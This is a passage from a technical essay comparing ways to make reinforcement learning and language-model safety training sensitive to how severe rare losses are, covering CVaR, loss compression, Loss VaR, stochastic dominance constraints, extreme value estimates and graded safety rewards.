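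The main drawback of restoring sensitivity to severity is noisier estimates. A policy with a 0.01% chance of losing a million and no other losses has a true CVaR of 2,000, but about 90% of batches of 1,000 runs contain no disaster and give an estimate of 0. Most of the others contain exactly one and give an estimate of 20,000. With a floor at 200, these estimates would be 0 and 4. Rescaling methods such as Pop-Art can keep updates to a manageable size without discarding severity, but they don't make the disaster appear in more batches.

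Statisticians face a similar trade-off when they estimate CVaR. *Range based risk measures and their applications* describes an alternative called range value at risk, which averages VaR over a range of tail fractions. Its estimates are more robust than CVaR's, but it leaves out the most extreme losses. If the range runs from 1% to 5%, A scores 25 and B scores 0, because B's disaster lies entirely in the excluded worst 1%. An agent that minimized this measure would choose B even with unclipped losses.

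### Compressing large losses

A designer can also shrink large losses instead of capping them, using a strictly increasing function such as log(1 + L). A loss of 100 becomes 4.62 and a loss of 10,000 becomes 9.21. The larger disaster always gets the larger penalty, so the agent can tell apart the two policies that each had a 1% chance of catastrophe. But a choice between gambles also depends on how much larger the penalty is, and here the logarithm turns a loss 100 times as large into a penalty only about twice as large.

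| Recorded loss | CVaR of A (α = 5%) | CVaR of B (α = 5%) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped at 100 | 40 | 20 | B |
| Clipped at 1,000 | 40 | 200 | A |
| log(1 + L) | 1.846 | 1.842 | B |
| Square root of L | 4 | 20 | A |
| L itself | 40 | 2,000 | A |

B's disaster is 100 times as bad as A's but half as likely. The logarithm makes B's penalty slightly less than twice as large as A's, so the agent still chooses B by a tiny margin. The square root makes B's penalty ten times as large, which is enough to reverse the choice.

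The square root gives wrong answers in other cases, though, and the logarithm does so in many more. Multiplying a large loss by ten adds only about 2.3 to its logarithm. An agent that minimizes the CVaR of log(1 + L) would therefore let B's disaster grow from 10,000 to 100,000 if its probability fell from 1% to 0.75%, even though the true CVaR would rise from 2,000 to 15,000.

Compression also makes the agent less willing to accept ordinary losses for the sake of safety. Chapman and colleagues prove that for a positive, bounded cost Y,

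CVaR(log Y) ≤ log CVaR(Y).

For option B, with Y = 1 + L, the left side is 1.84 and the right side is 7.60. Converted back into losses, these values mean that the agent would accept a certain loss of only about 5.3 to avoid B, although a certain loss of about 2,000 would be worth accepting under the designer's measure.

A learner can train on compressed losses and still minimize the CVaR of true losses if it undoes the compression before averaging. Suppose a network predicts the quantiles of log(1 + L), where L is the loss over a whole run. Because the logarithm preserves the order of outcomes, each predicted quantile converts exactly into a quantile of L, and the learner can then average the worst ones. However, an error of 0.1 in a predicted logarithm becomes an error of about 10% in the loss.

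### Measuring the distance from safety

Control engineers often have a physical quantity that indicates how badly a system has failed. Chapman and colleagues define a region where the system should stay and a function that measures how far outside it the system is. They apply CVaR to the largest distance reached during a run. Their "risk-sensitive safe set" contains the starting states from which some controller can keep this CVaR at or below a chosen limit.

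This generalizes the older approach based on probability. If the function is 1 outside the region and 0 inside it, and α is 100%, the limit applies to the probability of ever leaving the region, so severity again has no effect.

One example is a pair of connected stormwater tanks that can hold 3.5 and 5 feet of water. Severity is measured as the greatest height of water above either limit during two hours. Suppose one way of operating the valve causes an overflow of 0.1 feet in 2% of storms, while another causes an overflow of 1 foot in 1%. At α = 5%, the CVaR of the overflow is 0.04 feet for the first and 0.2 feet for the second, so a controller that minimizes CVaR would choose the smaller, more frequent overflow. If every overflow counted as 1, the values would be 0.4 and 0.2, and the controller would choose the larger, rarer one.

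The CVaR of a maximum is difficult to minimize, because the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far. Chapman and colleagues minimize an upper limit on it instead:

(1/γ) log( (1/α) E[Σ exp(γg)] ).

Here g is the distance at each step, the sum runs over all steps, and the designer chooses the parameter γ. The exponential is awkward to compute when distances are large. In their other example, a heating system should keep the temperature between 20 and 21 °C, and the temperature can be at most 2 degrees outside that range. They tried values of γ up to 20, and at γ = 20 a single term can already reach exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

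The distance function can also bring back a floor. The theory requires a bounded function, and engineers commonly clip the distance, so all failures beyond the limit count the same. The stormwater model covers water levels up to 5 and 6.5 feet, so it cannot represent an overflow of more than 1.5 feet. Distance is also only a proxy for harm, since a foot of water counts the same whether it stays for five minutes or two hours, and whether it floods a field or a hospital.

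The numerical examples test how close the upper limit is to the CVaR it replaces, not whether a graded distance produces milder failures than a binary one. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing behaviour in an earlier paper on the same two kinds of system, *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk*. They compared CVaR with an exponential criterion related to entropic risk. The exponential criterion could lower the average and variance of the cost, but this did not guarantee the lowest average over the worst outcomes. Both criteria used graded costs, so the comparison tests the choice of risk measure, not the choice between graded and binary costs.

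### Setting a limit for each level of severity

A designer who can't put an exact number on every disaster may still be able to sort disasters into levels and decide how often each level is tolerable. Frittelli, Maggis and Peri (2012), in *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function*, generalized VaR to take account of the balance between the probability of a loss and its size. Bignozzi, Burzoni and Munari (2018), in *Risk measures based on benchmark loss distributions*, built on this idea with a measure called Loss VaR. The designer specifies a(u), the highest acceptable probability of losing more than u. Loss VaR is then

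the largest value of VaR_{a(u)}(L) − u over all u ≥ 0.

If the result is positive, every loss would have to shrink by that amount for the policy to meet all the limits. For example, the limits might be a 5% chance of any loss, a 0.1% chance of a loss above 1,000 and a 0.001% chance of a loss above 10,000.

| Policy | CVaR (α = 5%) | Loss VaR | Meets the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of losing 100 (A) | 40 | 0 | Yes |
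| 1% chance of losing 10,000 (B) | 2,000 | 9,000 | No |
| 0.01% chance of losing 50,000 | 100 | 40,000 | No |
| 0.001% chance of losing 200 million | 40,000 | 0 | Yes |

The limits exclude the 0.01% chance of losing 50,000, which a CVaR limit of 100 allows. Bignozzi and colleagues point out that because CVaR averages over the tail, it cannot tightly control the chance of exceeding a particular loss.

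But the limits allow the 0.001% chance of losing 200 million, because they treat all losses above 10,000 alike, as a floor would. Bignozzi and colleagues note that Loss VaR takes the entire tail into account if the acceptable probability falls to zero as losses grow. Loss VaR becomes ordinary VaR if that probability is the same for every loss.

Like VaR, Loss VaR is surplus invariant, so gains in good outcomes can't offset a disaster. It does not reduce to VaR under He and Peng's theorem, because multiplying a firm's losses can push them past a stricter limit. Loss VaR also works when the average loss is infinite and CVaR has no finite value. However, the measured risk of two combined portfolios can exceed the sum of their separate risks, and testing the strict limits takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a loss has a probability below 0.001%, a tester needs about 300,000 runs without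 that loss.

Burzoni, Munari and Wang (2020), in *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*, instead limit CVaR separately at different tail fractions. For example, CVaR might have to stay below 100 for the worst 5% of outcomes and below 1,000 for the worst 0.1%. The 0.01% chance of losing 50,000 fails because its CVaR for the worst 0.1% is 5,000, and the 0.001% chance of losing 200 million exceeds both limits. *Risk measures based on target risk profiles* (2024) extends the approach to families of measures other than CVaR.

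If the designer sets only a finite number of these limits, an agent can still accept a larger loss in exchange for a lower probability, once that probability is below the smallest tail fraction. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 100 million has a CVaR of 2 at the 5% level and 100 at the 0.1% level, so it easily meets both limits.

### Constraining the whole cost distribution

A designer can use first-order stochastic dominance as a constraint instead of choosing separate limits. The new policy then has to be at least as good as an existing one at every level of loss. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this constraint to language models. The established method, Safe RLHF, trains one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. It then maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below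 a limit.

Chittepu and colleagues replace the limit on the average with a constraint on the distribution:

∫₀¹ (Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))₊ dq ≥ κ.

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, so Q(0.99) is the cost that 99% of responses do not exceed. The reference is the language model before this stage of training, and κ is the required improvement. The designer can also weight some quantiles more than others. For example, giving the worst quantiles equal weight and the rest none corresponds to CVaR.

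The formula adds up the new model's improvements at the quantiles where it is better and ignores the quantiles where it is worse. Suppose every response from the reference model costs 20, while the new model's responses cost 0 in 99% of cases and 10,000 in 1%. The integral is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so the new model meets a κ of 10 even though its average cost is 100. Weighting the worst 5% doesn't solve this, because the weighted integral is still 16, even though CVaR is 2,000 for the new model and 20 for the reference model.

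Chittepu and colleagues prove that the constraint guarantees an improvement of κ only if the new model is not worse at any quantile that carries weight. They say that any such worsening typically approaches zero near the end of training. A designer would need to check whether this holds for rare, severe failures, but a sample of ordinary size may contain none of them.

One experiment tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, using seven ways of weighting the quantiles. The cost model rated 93% of responses from Safe RLHF as safe, compared with 97% for the CVaR weighting and 94% to 96% for four other weightings. The figure was 92% for equal weights and 88% for a weighting based on VaR, and both varied a lot between training runs. The CVaR weighting lowered tail risk relative to Safe RLHF but raised the average cost.

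On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, another language model judged which of two responses was less harmful. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons, lost in 24.9% and tied in the rest. That difference is well within the variation between runs. Two other weightings that emphasize the tail did better, and one of them won 30.4% and lost 20.7%.

Both methods used the same cost model, so these results show the effect of the constraint, not of grading severity. The cost model may also compress differences in severity. It was trained on pairs of responses in which annotators marked the more harmful one, and the gap between two scores reflects how predictable that choice is. If annotators almost always identify the more harmful response, the gap can be similar whether that response is ten times or a thousand times as harmful as the other.

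### Extrapolating to rare disasters

When disasters are too rare to appear in most batches, extreme value theory, which Somavaji NS and colleagues' EVAC also uses, can estimate the far tail from losses that are large but less rare. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use it in a policy gradient method. They choose a threshold u, take the amount by which each larger loss exceeds it, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. When ξ is not zero, the estimate is

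CVaR_α ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], where s = P(L > u)/α.

For example, suppose 5% of runs lose more than 100, and the fit gives σ = 50 and ξ = 0.5. For the worst 0.2% of outcomes, s is 25 and the estimated CVaR is 1,000. With 2,000 runs, the method uses about 100 losses for this estimate, while the ordinary sample average uses four. But the estimate depends heavily on the fitted shape ξ. If ξ were 0.6, the estimated CVaR would be about 1,454.

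Davar and colleagues tested the method with 2,000 simulated losses per update and α = 0.2%. It approached the best policy faster than sample averaging did, especially when tails were heavy. This was an ideal case because the losses came from the same family of distributions that the method fits. In a more realistic test, the agent chose how much of an option's risk to hedge, at α = 0.1%. The method again had smaller errors than sample averaging, and its advantage was largest when each update used only 1,000 simulated price paths. Neither method fully converged to the best hedge. Both tests involved policies with a single adjustable parameter, and Davar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet suit policies with many parameters, such as deep neural networks.

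The method depends on the sizes of the excesses, which a floor removes. Suppose M = 100 and the threshold is 50, and that half of the excesses are 25 and clipping sets the other half to 50. One of the fitting formulas Davar and colleagues give then produces ξ = −4, which describes a tail that ends at a loss of about 97, so the floor appears in the fit as a natural limit on losses.

A statistician who knows about the floor could record the losses clipped there as "at least 100" and extrapolate their size from the smaller losses. This may give a reasonable estimate if large disasters are bigger versions of small accidents. But two policies with the same clipped losses would still get the same estimate, however different their real disasters were. EVAC had the same limitation in the experiments with fixed penalties.

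### Graded penalties for language models

Developers of language models have started to replace yes-or-no safety labels with graded ones. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. The new method instead judges the response and rewards it with

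r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with the safety policy has s = 1, a borderline or minor violation has a value in between, and a severe or definite violation has s = 0.

This rewards a minor violation more than a severe one, but every severe violation still earns 0, as does a safe answer with no helpfulness. Above 0, the multiplication also allows trade-offs between helpfulness and safety. A very helpful response with a minor violation (h = 1, s = 0.5) earns more than a fully safe response with h = 0.4.

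Yuan and colleagues also measured how severe the remaining failures were. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and had a language model rate the harm of each response as negligible, low, moderate or high. The models trained with the new method had a smaller share of their unsafe responses rated moderate or high.

The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risks. GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe responses than o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and only 14.7% of its unsafe responses were rated moderate or high in severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the safety training may explain only part of the improvement.

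Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated two smaller models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The models differed only in their safety training, and the reviewers judged 33% fewer responses clearly unsafe from the one trained with the new method. In the same kind of comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reduction was 50%.

In one category of the controlled comparison, malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the new method produced unsafe responses slightly more often, but Yuan and colleagues think these were probably less severe. If so, the model failed more often but less badly, which is the opposite of choosing B over A.

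Even the controlled comparison does not isolate the effect of the graded penalty, because the new method also rewards helpfulness and its training examples teach the model to give partial answers or suggest alternatives. Either change could make failures milder by leading the model to offer general information instead of dangerous details. Training a third model with the same examples and reward, but with s rounded to 0 or 1, would separate the penalty's effect from the others.

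A graded scale may also measure something other than the size of the harm. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a reward rubric that grades how fully a response carries out a harmful request, from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a complete, directly usable answer). The rubric's examples of the top grade include a slur, a scam and malware. Training on these grades discourages a model from giving complete help with harmful requests, but it doesn't discourage help more strongly when the request could do more damage.

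Another approach trains the reward model itself to distinguish degrees of severity. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) built a model that scores responses from 0 to 1 under a written safety policy. To create training data, they had a language model divide each type of violation into subcategories, rank these by severity, and write some guidelines that prohibit only the worst few and others that prohibit more. They then trained the reward model on pairs with the same conversation but different guidelines, one stricter than the other.

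They tested how often the reward model ordered pairs correctly when trained with and without the severity-ordered data. Both versions below leave out another kind of added training data, so the comparison isolates the effect of the severity pairs.

| Test set | Without severity pairs | With severity pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-Aug | 58.3% | 76.2% |
| Safe-RLHF | 66.1% | 76.6% |
| WildGuardMix-Aug | 57.4% | 65.7% |

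This is good evidence that a reward model can learn a severity ordering. But two of the three test sets vary how strict the guideline is, not how harmful the response is. Only the Safe-RLHF test uses human judgments about which response is safer.

Correct ordering is also not enough to choose between A and B. A reward model could rank every response correctly but space its scores logarithmically, and the scores would still favor rare, severe failures over common, mild ones.

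Jiang and colleagues also trained language models with the new reward and got a better combined score for safety and helpfulness than with other reward models. Much of the gain came from helpfulness. In one test, based on the policy of an Arab publisher, the safety score was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the safest alternative. The other reward models differed from the new one in more than severity training, and the scores do not separate mild violations from severe ones, so the comparison does not show whether the new reward made the remaining failures less harmful.
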